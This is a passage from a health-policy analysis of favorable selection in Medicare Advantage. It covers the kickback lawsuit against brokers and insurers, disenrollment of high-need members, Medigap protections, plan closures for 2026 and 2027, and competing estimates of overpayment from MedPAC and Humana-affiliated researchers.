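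On March 25, 2026, the chief judge of the federal court in Massachusetts let all seven False Claims Act counts proceed and dismissed only a claim for unjust enrichment. Casper (2026), in *Memorandum and Order*, reasoned that the alleged false claims were the insurers' requests for payment for the members they did enroll. Aetna and Humana had certified to CMS that they did not discriminate, and the government says it would not have paid if it had known otherwise. Casper also held that deliberately limiting the enrollment of disabled people would undercut the program's purpose. At this stage a judge must assume that the government's factual claims are true, so the ruling does not decide whether the alleged conduct occurred. eHealth said in the Becker's article *Judge rules Aetna, Elevance, Humana must face Medicare kickback allegations* that it was disappointed and would defend itself vigorously.

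On April 30, the companies asked the judge to reconsider the kickback counts, but not the discrimination counts (eHealth et al., *Defendants' Motion for Partial Reconsideration*, 2026). The government opposed the request on May 8. On May 27, the judge issued an order on discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. In June, the government agreed to let Shea drop his separate claims over another insurer, WellCare (U.S. Department of Justice, *Notice of the United States' Consent to Dismissal of Non-Intervened Claims*, 2026). In late August, the two sides were still arguing over whether to unseal early filings, and no court had decided whether the companies were liable.

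### Withdrawn commissions and scored callers

An insurer can discourage brokers from selling a plan by paying no commission on it. CMS sets a maximum commission but no minimum, so this is allowed, according to KFF Health News. Since the enrollment season for 2025, several large insurers have stopped paying commissions on some of their Medicare Advantage plans. Brokers have little reason to mention those plans, although anyone can still join them directly.

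Ending broker commissions on a plan reduces sales to healthy and sick people alike, so an insurer could do it just to shrink a plan that loses money. The insurer is selecting members if it ends commissions on plans whose benefits attract people who cost more than it is paid to cover them, and keeps paying commissions on the rest. There is no public evidence on how the health of new members changed in the plans that lost commissions.

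There is also no public evidence that insurers target digital advertising by people's predicted medical cost or profitability. The nearest documented practice is brokers' scoring of callers. eHealth predicted how likely each caller was to enroll, which insurer the caller would probably choose, and how much revenue the call would bring. GoHealth answered calls in order of their value to the business, and at times added points for callers likely to choose Anthem. These scores measured the broker's income, not the caller's future medical bills. They could still have favored healthier callers if insurers paid brokers more for enrolling them, as the government says Aetna and Humana did. Brokers would not have needed to predict medical cost to do this, because callers typically entered their date of birth and ZIP code before they reached an agent.

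## How high-need members come to leave a plan

A plan may not expel a member for becoming ill, but members can choose to leave, and a plan's rules affect who does. Most Medicare Advantage members can change plans or return to traditional Medicare only from October 15 to December 7 and from January to March each year. Nursing home residents and people with Medicaid get more chances to switch. A costly member may leave because the network lacks the right specialist, the plan refuses or delays care, or copayments for one treatment are high. An insurer can also close the whole plan.

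If an unprofitable member leaves for another private plan, a competitor takes on the loss. If the member returns to traditional Medicare, the government pays the bills directly.

### Which members leave, and where they go

Most people who leave choose another private plan. Meyers, Ryan and Trivedi (2023), in *Trends in Cumulative Disenrollment in the Medicare Advantage Program, 2011-2020*, studied 82.4 million members, excluding departures caused by a move or a closure. Among members without Medicaid, 13.2 percent had left their contract after one year and 48.3 percent after five. (A contract can include several plans from the same insurer.) Only 8.9 percent had switched to traditional Medicare within five years.

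After one year, 17.8 percent of the sickest fifth of members had left, compared with 14.0 percent of the healthiest fifth. After five years, the figures were 54.0 and 48.1 percent. The researchers judged illness from prescriptions to limit the effect of coding intensity. Since nearly half of even the healthiest members left within five years, most turnover probably has little to do with illness.

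Balkan, Shroff and Meyers (2025), in *Medicare Advantage Rapid Disenrollment Trends*, found that the share of people joining a new plan in the fall who left it the next spring rose from 4 percent in 2017 to 12.2 percent in 2022. Some of the rise may come from a 2019 rule change. Before then, the winter window for leaving a plan was shorter, and members could use it only to return to traditional Medicare.

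The differences are much larger among people who use expensive care. In *High-Cost Patients Had Substantial Rates Of Leaving Medicare Advantage* (2015), Rahman and colleagues measured movement both ways between private plans and traditional Medicare from 2010 to 2011, because sick people might change insurance more often than healthy people. Among people in long-term nursing home care, 17 percent of those in private plans left for traditional Medicare, and 3 percent of those in traditional Medicare moved the other way. The rates were 9 and 4 percent for people with short nursing home stays, and 8 and 3 percent for people who received home health care.

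Meyers and colleagues, in *Analysis of Drivers of Disenrollment and Plan Switching Among Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries* (2019), compared 1.3 million high-need members with 14.6 million others in 2014 and 2015. Among members without Medicaid, 4.6 percent of high-need people and 3.3 percent of others switched to traditional Medicare, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *What Is Driving Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries to Disenroll or Switch Plans?* (2019). Among members with Medicaid, 14.8 percent of high-need people and 4.6 percent of others switched.

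People with dementia also leave more often than other members. In *Medicare Advantage Enrollment and Disenrollment Among Persons With Alzheimer Disease*, James, Trivedi and Meyers (2023) studied people who had used hospital, nursing home, rehabilitation or home health care between 2011 and 2018. Each year, 6.3 percent of members with dementia moved to traditional Medicare, compared with 3.9 percent of other members. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and use of care, the rates were 5.0 and 4.0 percent. About 11 percent of both groups moved to another private contract, so the extra departures of people with dementia were almost all to traditional Medicare. Plans received nothing extra for a dementia diagnosis in those years, because CMS did not add dementia to Medicare's payment formula until 2020.

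A more recent study, led by Mark Meiselbach of Johns Hopkins University, compared members before and after they fell ill. It started with members who had none of eight serious conditions through 2018, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Advantage enrollees more likely to leave after new complex diagnosis* (2026). In 2019, 219,942 of them developed at least one, while 834,984 developed none through 2021. Departures rose by 3.3 percentage points more among those who developed a condition than among those who did not. Moves to traditional Medicare made up 2.8 of those points, according to the Becker's article *Medicare Advantage disenrollment jumps with each complex diagnosis*.

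The increase was 8.6 points for Alzheimer's disease and between 2.9 and 5.0 points for the other conditions. It was 1.4 points for people with one new condition and 12.8 points for people with four or more, though that group had only 1,010 members. Because the study measures changes over time, lasting differences between the two groups cannot explain the result, so it is the best evidence in these studies that falling ill leads people to leave.

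Some measures of illness do not predict leaving. TechTarget describes a study of survey data from 2009 to 2019 in which members with multiple chronic conditions were no more likely than others to switch to traditional Medicare, and only 2.8 to 4.0 percent of them did so. But many older people live for years with stable chronic conditions, whereas a new diagnosis or nursing home stay usually means a person suddenly needs much more care.

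The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2021 that members in their last year of life left their plans for traditional Medicare at more than twice the rate of other members. It estimated that these departures cost Medicare an extra $422 million in 2016 and $490 million in 2017.

The same pattern appears among members who are not dying. KFF found that people who left private plans cost Medicare 27 percent more than similar people who had been in traditional Medicare all along, and that the gap remained after adjustment for health risk. This would be expected if plans were losing members whose care cost more than the plans were paid for them. But some of the extra spending may have been for care that members had put off, or that their plan had refused, before they left.

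### What drives costly members out

Geoffrey Hoffman and colleagues found that trouble getting care was a stronger predictor of returning to traditional Medicare than of switching to another private plan, according to the University of Michigan's *What makes someone leave a Medicare Advantage plan?* Members in poor health reported twice as much trouble getting care as others, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Churn and Burn*. Members of plans with high out-of-pocket costs were also 1.47 times as likely to leave.

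Cost sharing can drive out expensive patients even when a plan is no less generous than traditional Medicare and does not aim its charges at anyone. Liu, Pittman and colleagues (2024), in *Medigap-guaranteed issue associated with Medicare Advantage disenrollment for beneficiaries*, give the example of Opdivo, a cancer drug that doctors administer. In 2019, private plans generally charged 20 percent for such drugs, as traditional Medicare does. For Opdivo, that came to an average of $10,200 a year, so a plan member would pay the yearly limit, typically $6,700. In traditional Medicare, a patient with private supplemental insurance, known as Medigap, might pay only a premium of $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. A patient who could buy that policy would save about $4,300 a year by leaving the plan, while a healthy member would not have this reason to leave.

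Health care providers may also encourage patients to leave a plan. Traditional Medicare paid nursing facilities about 23 percent more than private plans did for similar services, according to *Preferred Provider Relationships Between Medicare Advantage Plans and Skilled Nursing Facilities* (Goldberg, Keohane and colleagues, 2018). A facility therefore earns more if a patient switches to traditional Medicare, and long-term residents can switch without waiting for the enrollment season. So some of the high departure rate among nursing home residents may be due to facilities' financial interests rather than anything the plans did.

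A restricted network does not necessarily make patients leave a plan. Goldberg and colleagues studied 529,962 members who entered a nursing facility in 2012 or 2013. Plans with higher quality ratings sent their patients to fewer facilities, and those patients were less likely to leave their plans. A plan with many members in one facility can afford to send its own doctors and nurses there regularly, which may prevent hospital stays and make the patients more willing to remain.

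Plans have financial reasons both to keep and to lose patients who enter nursing facilities. A nursing facility stay may raise a patient's expected costs by more than it raises the risk score, but a high departure rate lowers a plan's quality rating, which reduces its payments and its appeal to new members. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that a plan could send costly patients to lower-quality facilities so that those patients leave the plan, though they did not observe plans doing this.

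### How Medigap keeps sick members in private plans

Many members who would like to return to traditional Medicare cannot afford to. Patients there pay 20 percent of the cost of doctors' services, with no yearly limit, and most people without Medicaid or employer coverage buy Medigap to cover those charges. For the first six months after a person aged 65 or over enrolls in the part of Medicare that covers doctors, insurers must sell them Medigap whatever their health. After that, insurers in most states may charge sick applicants more or refuse them. Only Connecticut, Maine, Massachusetts and New York guarantee access after the six months.

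Someone who joins a private plan at 65 and develops cancer at 72 may therefore have no affordable way back.

Kwon, Jazowski and colleagues compared states with different Medigap protections to test how much those protections affect whether members switch plans (*Medigap Protection and Plan Switching Among Medicare Advantage Enrollees With Cancer*, 2025). They followed 180,057 members aged 69 and over who were diagnosed with cancer between 2014 and 2019 and did not have Medicaid. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison among 2.8 million members in 2020, including 12,064 who had received one of ten expensive drugs that doctors administer.

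| Share leaving for traditional Medicare in a year | States with guaranteed Medigap | States without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before a cancer diagnosis | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| After a cancer diagnosis | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| No expensive drug | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Expensive drug | 4.8% | 1.1% |

Liu and colleagues' comparison includes states with no Medigap protections. In four other states, which require a standard Medigap price but let insurers refuse applicants, 2.8 percent of people on the expensive drugs left their plans.

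Before a cancer diagnosis, members left their plans at similar rates in states where Medigap was open to everyone and in states where it wasn't. After diagnosis, the rate more than doubled in the states with open access and stayed flat in the others. Cancer patients in Texas probably want wider access to specialists for much the same reasons as those in New York, so the flat rate in Texas is poor evidence that patients there were satisfied with their plans.

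Kwon and colleagues also checked members with Medicaid, who don't need Medigap because Medicaid pays most of what traditional Medicare charges them. How often these members left after a cancer diagnosis did not differ significantly between the two groups of states. This makes it unlikely that something else about the states, such as narrower networks, caused the gap. However, the study covered only three states with guaranteed access, because its data did not include Maine. The comparison by Liu and colleagues is weaker because it doesn't follow people from before they needed the drug. But the gap between states was wider for the more expensive drugs, as one would expect if Medigap were the reason.

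Cancer patients returned to traditional Medicare at higher rates in the states that guarantee access than in the others, by 1.6 percentage points in the year of diagnosis and 3.0 points in the year after. If rates in the other states had been higher by the same amounts, roughly 6,000 more of the 138,271 cancer patients there would have returned over the two years.

Even that probably understates how many people wanted to leave. Guaranteed access had a larger effect in wealthier areas, which suggests that the price of Medigap still kept some people from leaving even where insurers had to accept them. An earlier study that Liu and colleagues cite found no significant difference in overall departure rates between states with and without these protections, but people who left in states without them were more likely to be back in a private plan the next year. Some of them may have discovered only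 after leaving that they could not get affordable Medigap.

Medigap rules also affect how much a plan can gain from treating costly members badly. If a cancer patient in Texas is unhappy with a plan but cannot buy Medigap, the patient may stay and the plan may keep losing money, unless a competitor's plan looks better. In New York, which guarantees access to Medigap, the same patient's costs are more likely to move to traditional Medicare and the Medigap insurer. Extending that guarantee to every state would give sick people more choice, but it would also make it easier for private plans to get rid of them and could raise Medigap premiums for everyone.

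### Refusals of nursing care and the use of algorithms

Private plans can require approval before they pay for care, and refusals are among the most direct ways to make a sick member unhappy. Many disputes over refusals concern post-acute care, the weeks in a nursing or rehabilitation facility that often follow a hospital stay. In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 percent of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The company's refusal rate for nursing facilities rose from 1.4 percent in 2019 to 12.6 percent in 2022.

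UnitedHealthcare was automating more of its reviews during those years. It also worked with naviHealth, a company with the same owner, whose software uses the records of similar patients to predict how long a patient will need care. The timing does not prove that the software caused the refusals, since UnitedHealthcare could have tightened its policies without it.

Former patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it let the software's predictions override doctors' judgment. The company says the software guides its staff and does not decide coverage. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides state insurance law. He allowed the breach-of-contract claims to proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. Since 2024, CMS rules have required plans to base coverage decisions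 on each patient's circumstances, so a prediction alone cannot justify ending a stay.

Refusing care saves a plan money even if the patient never leaves. Suppose a plan saves $5,000 by ending a $500-a-day nursing stay ten days early. Suppose the refusal also makes the patient 10 percentage points more likely to leave, and the plan expects to lose $10,000 on the patient in later years. The expected gain from the higher chance of leaving is $1,000, a fifth of the immediate saving. Selection would be the larger motive only if the expected future loss exceeded $50,000.

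Refusals of post-acute care are also unlikely to affect who joins a plan, because few applicants expect to need it. The refusals look more like cost control, though they may also drive out some unprofitable patients. The evidence of selection would be stronger if plans refused care more often to patients they expected to be unprofitable than to others with the same medical need. The Senate staff's refusal rates do not separate these two groups.

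### Plan closures for 2026 and 2027

An insurer can also end a plan for all its members, either everywhere or in certain counties. In *Forced Disenrollments Among Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Following 2026 Plan Exits*, Meiselbach, Lavallee and colleagues (2026) counted the people who lost their plans this way by matching enrollment in each county with CMS's lists of discontinued plans, excluding employer plans. From 2018 to 2024, an average of 1.0 percent of Medicare Advantage members lost their plan each year. The share rose to 6.9 percent in 2025. In 2026 it reached 10.0 percent, or 2.9 million people, and 92.2 percent in Vermont.

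KFF's *Most Medicare Beneficiaries Affected by Plan Terminations in 2025* gives a slightly smaller number, 2.6 million, but a larger share, 13 percent, because it covers only individual plans with drug coverage. KFF suggests that the plans may have closed because members used more care and payments grew more slowly, due partly to changes in risk adjustment.

In September 2026, it became clear that many more plans would close at the end of the year. UnitedHealthcare had apparently dropped about 13 percent of its plans across 18 states, according to an analyst's note described in *Medicare Advantage plans appear to be cutting benefits in 2027* (Owens, 2026). Humana had estimated that its exits would affect about 600,000 members. By October, the number of UnitedHealthcare members in discontinued plans was about 390,000, according to *United, Humana Medicare Advantage plan cuts expected to hit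 1M Americans* (Blake, 2026). Across all insurers, 3.1 million members of Medicare Advantage plans with drug coverage will lose their plan, and insurers are merging the plans of another 1.4 million into others that they offer (KFF, *More Than 4 Million Medicare Beneficiaries Will Have Their Medicare Advantage*, 2026).

Yet the number of plans offered nationally will hardly change, falling from 5,553 to 5,532 (Parduhn's *Here's how much insurers are cutting Medicare Advantage plans for 2027* (2026)). Insurers are therefore opening nearly as many plans as they close. Brooks Conway, of the actuarial consultancy Oliver Wyman, said that insurers end a plan either to lose its customers or to move them to a more profitable plan, which typically offers less (Fortune's *UnitedHealthcare and Humana are ending Medicare Advantage plans for nearly 1 million* (2026)).

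### Whether closures single out costly members

Closing a plan ends coverage for its healthy and sick members alike, so it is a crude way to get rid of particular members. The earlier plan with 70 light users and 30 heavy users, for example, loses $300,000 a year. If the insurer leaves the county, it ends that loss but also gives up the 70 profitable members.

If the insurer instead offers a replacement plan with a narrower network, the outcome depends on who accepts. Suppose all 70 light users accept, but 20 of the 30 heavy users go elsewhere to keep their doctors. Although the old plan closed for everyone, the replacement has kept all the healthy members and lost most of the sick ones, so the insurer now makes $180,000 even if nobody's costs change.

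Some of the evidence on the 2026 closures fits this second case. Preferred provider organizations, which pay part of the cost of care outside their networks, covered 49 percent of the people who lost their plans but 31 percent of everyone else. These plans may attract people who want to keep particular specialists and who cost more than their scores predict. They are also harder to run cheaply because the insurer has less control over where members get care, so an insurer might close them even if their members were average.

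Other evidence suggests that insurers did not simply target people with serious illness. Special-needs plans, many of whose members are poor or chronically ill, covered only 5 percent of the people who lost their plans, compared with 21 percent of the rest. Counties where members lost their plans were not noticeably sicker either. People in traditional Medicare had an average risk score of 0.99 in those counties and 1.03 elsewhere. But Meiselbach and colleagues did not measure the health of the members who lost their plans.

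The benefit cuts for 2027 do not clearly show that insurers are trying to keep healthy members. According to the analyst's note, insurers are raising copayments for specialists, which would tend to deter sick people, but they are also cutting dental benefits and some plans' payments toward members' Medicare premiums, which appeal to healthy people too. Humana's chief executive said the company was aiming for a pre-tax margin of at least 3 percent in 2028. An insurer with that target would cut whatever lost money, whether or not the losses came from unfavorable selection.

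Sicker members have been more likely than others to move to traditional Medicare after their Medicare Advantage contracts ended. Dixit, Trivedi and Meyers (2024), in *Contract Termination and Insurance Enrollment Among Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries*, followed 117,681 members whose contracts ended between 2016 and 2018. Of these, 20.1 percent moved to traditional Medicare, compared with 6.2 percent of members whose contracts continued. Among those whose contracts ended, the share was about 31 percent for people who had been in hospital that year, 18 percent for those who had not, and about 41 percent for those who had used a nursing home.

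A closure makes it easier for sick members to leave private plans, because federal law lets people who lose their plan buy certain Medigap policies regardless of their health. Some of the 20.1 percent who moved to traditional Medicare may not have chosen it, since people who don't pick a new plan go there automatically. Dixit and colleagues suggest that insurers may be ending contracts to avoid members they see as risky, but their data do not show why the contracts ended. People with Medicaid made up 23 percent of members in the terminated contracts and about 24 percent in other contracts, so there is no sign that insurers singled out that group.

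Closures can also push other insurers out of a market. According to Meiselbach, as reported by Healthcare Brew (2026), when some plans left Vermont in 2025, their unprofitable members moved to the remaining plans, which may have hurt those plans' profits enough to make them leave for 2026. Vermont had only 52,000 Medicare Advantage members in 2024, and local conditions made insurers' losses there worse. But the same could happen elsewhere if the members of a closed plan cost more than their risk scores predict, because each insurer that leaves makes the remaining plans' members less profitable on average.

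## What Medicare Advantage shows about selection before and after better risk adjustment

Studies of how benefits, advertising and departures affect private plan membership do not show how much less members cost overall than Medicare's payments assume. In the mid-1990s Medicare paid plans 95 percent of local average spending, adjusted by a demographic formula, and expected to save money. *How Much Favorable Selection Is Left in Medicare Advantage?* (Newhouse, Price and colleagues, 2014) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that Medicare instead paid 8 percent more for plan members than they would have cost in traditional Medicare. The two figures imply that members would have cost about 12 percent less than the formula predicted.

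Medicare introduced the CMS-HCC model to correct this, basing 30 percent of each payment on it in 2004, 50 percent in 2005, 75 percent in 2006 and 100 percent from 2007. Economists still disagree about how well it worked.

### What happened when payments began to follow diagnoses

Brown and colleagues calculated that the new formula, on its own, would pay plans about $3,000 a year less than the old formula for people in the lowest quarter of risk scores, and about $6,700 more for people between the 75th and 99th percentiles. Plans no longer had a reason to avoid everyone with a serious diagnosis.

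To see who joined, Brown and colleagues used a national survey that follows about 11,000 Medicare beneficiaries a year and links their answers to their medical claims. They took people who had spent a full year in traditional Medicare between 1994 and 2005, and compared those who joined a private plan the next year with those who stayed. Old claims list diagnoses, so they could calculate the score that the 2004 formula would have given someone who joined a plan in 1996. They then estimated

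spending in the year before = γ × (joined a plan) + β × (joined a plan after 2003) + λ × (risk score) + year effect

Here γ is the pre-reform gap between joiners and stayers with the same score, and β is the change in that gap after the reform. Similar regressions that don't control for the score measure the gaps in scores and in total spending.

| People who joined a plan, compared with people who stayed | Before the reform | After it |
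|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.305 lower | 0.199 lower |
| Spending in the year before | $2,847 lower | $3,020 lower |
| Spending, for people with the same score | $172 higher | $1,046 lower |

The new formula would have predicted the costs of people who joined before 2004 almost exactly, since the $172 gap is well within the margin of error. If the same kinds of people had kept joining, the reform would have removed nearly all the overpayment for them. Instead, plans began to attract people with higher risk scores whose costs were low for those scores, and the joiners' total spending stayed as far below the stayers' as before.

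The estimated $1,218 fall in joiners' spending at a given score is imprecise because only 464 people in the survey joined plans after the reform. Its 95 percent range is about $30 to $2,400. When Brown and colleagues used CMS's own scores for 2004 to 2006 instead of their reconstructed ones, the gap after the reform was larger, at $1,657.

Estimating the overpayment for all members required a different method, because Medicare has no claims for people already in private plans. Deaths served as a stand-in for costs, since they explain more of the variation in spending than the risk score does. Members of private plans were 1.4 percentage points less likely to die in a given year than people in traditional Medicare. The risk scores that set payments accounted for about three quarters of that gap before the reform and less than 30 percent afterwards. The unexplained part of the gap grew by 0.613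 percentage points. A death adds about $51,700 to a person's costs for the year, so that increase comes to about $317 per member.

Overpayment rose by a total of $736 to $988 per member, or at least 9 percent of average spending, including general increases in payment rates that plans received regardless of whom they enrolled. Selection accounts for only $317 of this, and some of the $317 may be coding intensity. If plans record more diagnoses, their members will look healthier than their scores suggest even without selection. The comparison of joiners and stayers avoids this problem because all its scores come from traditional Medicare claims. Brown and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence that overpayments fell on balance.

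They also looked for signs that plans had responded to particular errors in the formula. The formula had a single payment for breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, although women with these cancers cost about $1,200 a year less than men. Before the reform, both women and men in this category were less likely than other beneficiaries to join private plans. Afterwards, women became more likely to join, but men did not. Across the ten largest disease categories, each divided by sex, people were more likely to join after the reform if the formula overpaid for their group. There was no such relationship before the reform.

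The pattern appeared only when the payments changed, so a lasting preference for private plans among some patients could not explain it. But the sample was small, with 464 joiners spread over twenty groups, and the study did not observe what plans did to attract patients.

### Why another group found that selection fell

Newhouse, Huang and Price (2012) judged the reforms much more favorably. They found that the gaps in predicted spending and adjusted death rates between people who joined private plans and people who stayed in traditional Medicare narrowed markedly.

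The first of these findings is consistent with Brown and colleagues' finding that joiners' scores moved closer to stayers' scores. Predicted spending shows whether plans still avoid people with serious diagnoses, but not whether the people who join cost less than others with the same diagnoses. Newhouse and colleagues therefore estimated an approximation of the equation above on a much larger dataset. They found that selection had fallen markedly among people aged 65 and over who lived in the community and had no Medicaid, though a modest amount remained. The published version of the study, *How Much Selection Is Left in Medicare Advantage?* (Newhouse, 2015), covers 2001 to 2010.

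The difference in sample size matters, since a few hundred joiners could have had unusually low costs by chance, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Brown and colleagues point out that MedPAC, using records of all Medicare beneficiaries, found almost the same degree of selection at a given risk score in 2007 and 2008 as their own study had found for earlier years.

The two groups also studied different periods. The data of Brown and colleagues end in 2006, when the old formula still had some weight and plans were still adjusting. The later years also included a new limit on when members could leave private plans. Until 2006, members could leave at the end of any month, so someone with a new diagnosis who wanted a specialist outside the network could return to traditional Medicare almost at once. Medicare locked members in for the last six months of 2006 and the last nine months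 of each year from 2007. This kept more newly sick people in private plans, at least for a time. The rule did not apply to people with Medicaid.

Payment rates rose too. Leaving selection aside, plans received about 104 percent of traditional Medicare's costs from 2001 to 2003, 108 percent from 2004 to 2006, and 113 to 114 percent from 2007 to 2009. Generous rates can reduce selection even if the formula doesn't improve. In the earlier example of healthy people, people in remission from cancer and people in chemotherapy, a plan does best by attracting only those in remission. If Medicare raises every payment by a fifth, the plan earns 3.4 on each person in remission after paying to attract them, but it earns 4.8 on all three together if it accepts one person of each kind and spends nothing on selection. Enrollment in private plans did grow by 63 percent between 2006 and 2010, from 6.8 million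 to 11.1 million.

Brown and colleagues ended their study in 2006 partly for this reason. If higher rates caused much of the later fall in selection, Medicare reduced selection largely by overpaying plans for nearly everyone.

Newhouse and colleagues also covered a narrower group in their main result. They left out people who had disabilities, were on Medicaid or lived in institutions, because they considered trends among them hard to judge. Few of these people were in private plans, and the law created new kinds of plan for some of them. Brown and colleagues left out only people with kidney failure. The 2014 paper by Newhouse and colleagues disclosed that he was a director of Aetna and that one co-author had consulted for Kaiser Permanente. Both companies sell Medicare Advantage plans.

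Newhouse and colleagues have the better evidence on how much selection remained by 2010 among older people without Medicaid, because their sample is larger and covers a longer period. Brown and colleagues better show how plans' membership changed just after the reform. Since 2010, the share of Medicare beneficiaries in private plans has grown from about a quarter to more than half, so neither study shows how much selection there is now.

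### How MedPAC measures selection

MedPAC publishes the most widely cited current estimate. It starts, as the earlier studies did, with what people cost before they joined a plan. For each person it calculates

selection percentage = actual spending ÷ (county average spending × risk score)

The county average is what traditional Medicare spends in the county on a person with a risk score of 1.0. Suppose the average is $12,000 and a woman has a score of 1.25, so her predicted cost is $15,000. If she cost $13,500 in her last year in traditional Medicare, her selection percentage is 90. A plan cannot have caused the $1,500 difference by managing her care or recording extra diagnoses, because she had not joined one yet.

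In every year from 2007 to 2022, people who switched to Medicare Advantage the following year cost, on average, between 87 and 96 percent of the predicted amount. The average was lowest for those who joined in 2023, who in 2022 cost 13 percent less than predicted.

These figures don't apply directly to all members, because people who cost unusually little in one year tend to cost closer to the average later. They may have put off an operation or had an exceptionally healthy year. Nobody can observe what a member who joined in 2018 would have cost traditional Medicare in 2023, so MedPAC estimates it from people who stayed in traditional Medicare.

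It sorts those people into 110 groups by how their costs compared with the prediction in the starting year, whether they died in the year under study, the next year or later, and, for those who lived longer, whether they had Medicaid. It matches each plan member to one of the groups and then calculates

current selection percentage = percentage before joining + average change in the matched group

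If a member was at 92 percent before joining, and the matched group's average rose from 95 to 97 percent over the same years, the member's current figure is 94 percent. The calculation captures changes in the formula because they also alter the matched group's scores. It reflects the departure of costly members too, because it covers only people still in private plans in the year under study.

This method requires two full years in traditional Medicare before a person joins a private plan, one for diagnoses and one for spending. In 2023 about 8 million members qualified, or 26 percent of those without kidney failure. Another 9 percent had the two years but failed other tests, such as living in one county throughout the year. A further 30 percent had switched after less than two full years, and 35 percent had joined a private plan as soon as they became eligible for Medicare. MedPAC assigns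 each of these unobserved members, roughly three quarters of the total, the average for observed members who joined in the same year, had the same Medicaid status and matched them in whether and when they died.

### From 91 percent to $57 billion

For 2023 the selection percentage for all members was 91. Put in dollars, for every $100 that Medicare's system predicted a group of members would cost, they would actually have cost $91 in traditional Medicare. The extra $9 is 9 percent of the prediction, but it is 9.9 percent of the $91:

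100 ÷ 91 − 1 = 0.099, or about 10 percent

MedPAC uses the second percentage because it compares payments with what the government would otherwise have spent. By this measure, selection added 9 to 11 percent to payments in each year from 2015 to 2023, while private plans' share of beneficiaries grew substantially.

Growth in Medicare Advantage enrollment could increase or reduce selection. As more people join, plans' members might become more like other Medicare beneficiaries. But the people left in traditional Medicare may increasingly be those with good supplemental insurance, who use more care because they pay little for it. Since Medicare bases its payments to plans on those people's costs, even an average person would then be profitable for a plan.

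Selection is projected to add 11 percent, or $57 billion, to Medicare Advantage payments in 2026, based on the average of the estimates for 2022 and 2023. Coding intensity is projected to add another $22 billion. Without either effect, payments would be about $3 billion below traditional Medicare's costs, so the projected overpayment is $76 billion, and selection accounts for three quarters of it.

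MedPAC knows what the observed members cost before they joined, so the main uncertainties are how their costs would have changed since and the costs of the other members. It tested the first by matching people on one more characteristic at a time. The result for 2023 was between 89.6 and 90.6 percent whether MedPAC added risk scores, past spending, Medicaid status, race or private plans' share of the local market. In an earlier test, it matched members only with people who stayed in traditional Medicare for a time but later joined a plan, and found more selection. This suggests that the main method may understate selection.

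### Humana's lower estimate

*Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* (Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues, July 2026) estimated that selection raised payments by 4.9 to 5.8 percent from 2020 to 2022, about half of MedPAC's estimate. All the authors work for Humana, which would lose money if Medicare cut payments to correct for selection. Their method still deserves attention because it addresses the biggest weakness in MedPAC's method, the lack of data on some members' earlier costs in traditional Medicare.

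The researchers used a 5 percent sample of Medicare beneficiaries, including about 1.4 million plan members. About a third of these members had switched from traditional Medicare with enough history for MedPAC's method, so the researchers estimated selection among them much as MedPAC does. For the rest, they used encounter data, the records of visits and treatments that plans send to CMS. These records omit what plans paid, so they applied traditional Medicare's prices to each service. They then compared the two groups' costs, divided by their risk scores, while both were in private plans.

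| 2022 | Switched from traditional Medicare | Other members | All members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost, adjusted for risk | $755 | $729 | $739 |
| Selection percentage | 96.6% | 93.3% | 94.5% |
| Overpayment from selection | 3.6% | 7.2% | 5.8% |

The 96.6 percent comes from the switchers' costs before they joined. Dividing $755 by 96.6 percent gives $782, the implied monthly cost of a comparable person in traditional Medicare. Dividing $729 by $782 gives 93.3 percent for the members who did not switch. So this method also shows more selection among those members, but much less than MedPAC's method does.

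Bozzi and colleagues tried to reproduce MedPAC's whole method and got 8.2 to 8.8 percent, compared with MedPAC's own figure of 11 percent for 2022. Nearly half of the gap between MedPAC's 11 percent and Humana's 5.8 percent was therefore there before the researchers made any deliberate changes. They had a much smaller sample, data that began two years later, and an incomplete description of MedPAC's steps.

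Their most persuasive test uses no encounter data. They repeated MedPAC's way of assigning percentages to unobserved members but also matched people by age, and the estimate for 2022 fell from 8.6 to 5.6 percent. Among other members, 62 percent are under 75, compared with 48 percent of switchers. Younger members cost more relative to their risk scores, especially near death. Among members who died, those aged 65 to 74 cost $2,658 a month after risk adjustment, compared with $2,148 for older ones. If MedPAC assigns unobserved members who died young the figure for switchers who mostly died old, it will underestimate their costs. Age is not among the five characteristics that MedPAC added in its own tests, and repeating the age-matched test on MedPAC's full data would show whether the effect is real.

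The encounter-data estimate is less certain because it compares switchers with members who did not switch after plans have begun to manage their care. Any difference in how plans treat the two groups can therefore look like a difference in selection. Members who did not switch are more likely to be in health maintenance organizations, which control care more tightly than other plans, so the estimate adjusts these members' costs to the mix of plan types that switchers chose.

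That adjustment may remove selection from the estimate along with the effect of tighter control. A person who rarely sees doctors has less reason to mind a restrictive plan, so people who choose such plans may already have cost less than their scores predicted. By the study's 2022 figures, leaving out this adjustment alone would raise the estimate for all members from 5.8 to about 8 percent. Bozzi and colleagues report that omitting both this adjustment and the one for geography adds 2.6 to 3.4 points. They keep both because they think plan type and location can affect the spending of people with the same risk score for reasons unrelated to selection.

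Other assumptions lower the estimate. If plans record more diagnoses the longer a person stays, long-standing members have inflated scores and their costs look low by comparison. Allowing for this cut the estimate by 2.6 points. In every variation tested, the estimate stayed below MedPAC's published figures. The main comparison was with MedPAC's 2025 report, which put selection at 10 to 15 percent for 2020 to 2022. MedPAC has since revised its method, partly to correct an error in counting members who died, and the revision lowered its estimates for 2017 to 2020 by 2 to 3 points.

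Some estimates are higher than MedPAC's. Bozzi and colleagues cite one of 14.4 percent from the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Institute.

### People who join when they first become eligible

About a third of Medicare Advantage members never used traditional Medicare, so they have no costs there to compare with a prediction. Researchers have instead looked at the insurance these members had earlier. MedPAC draws on two such studies, although neither was designed to measure selection in Medicare's payments.

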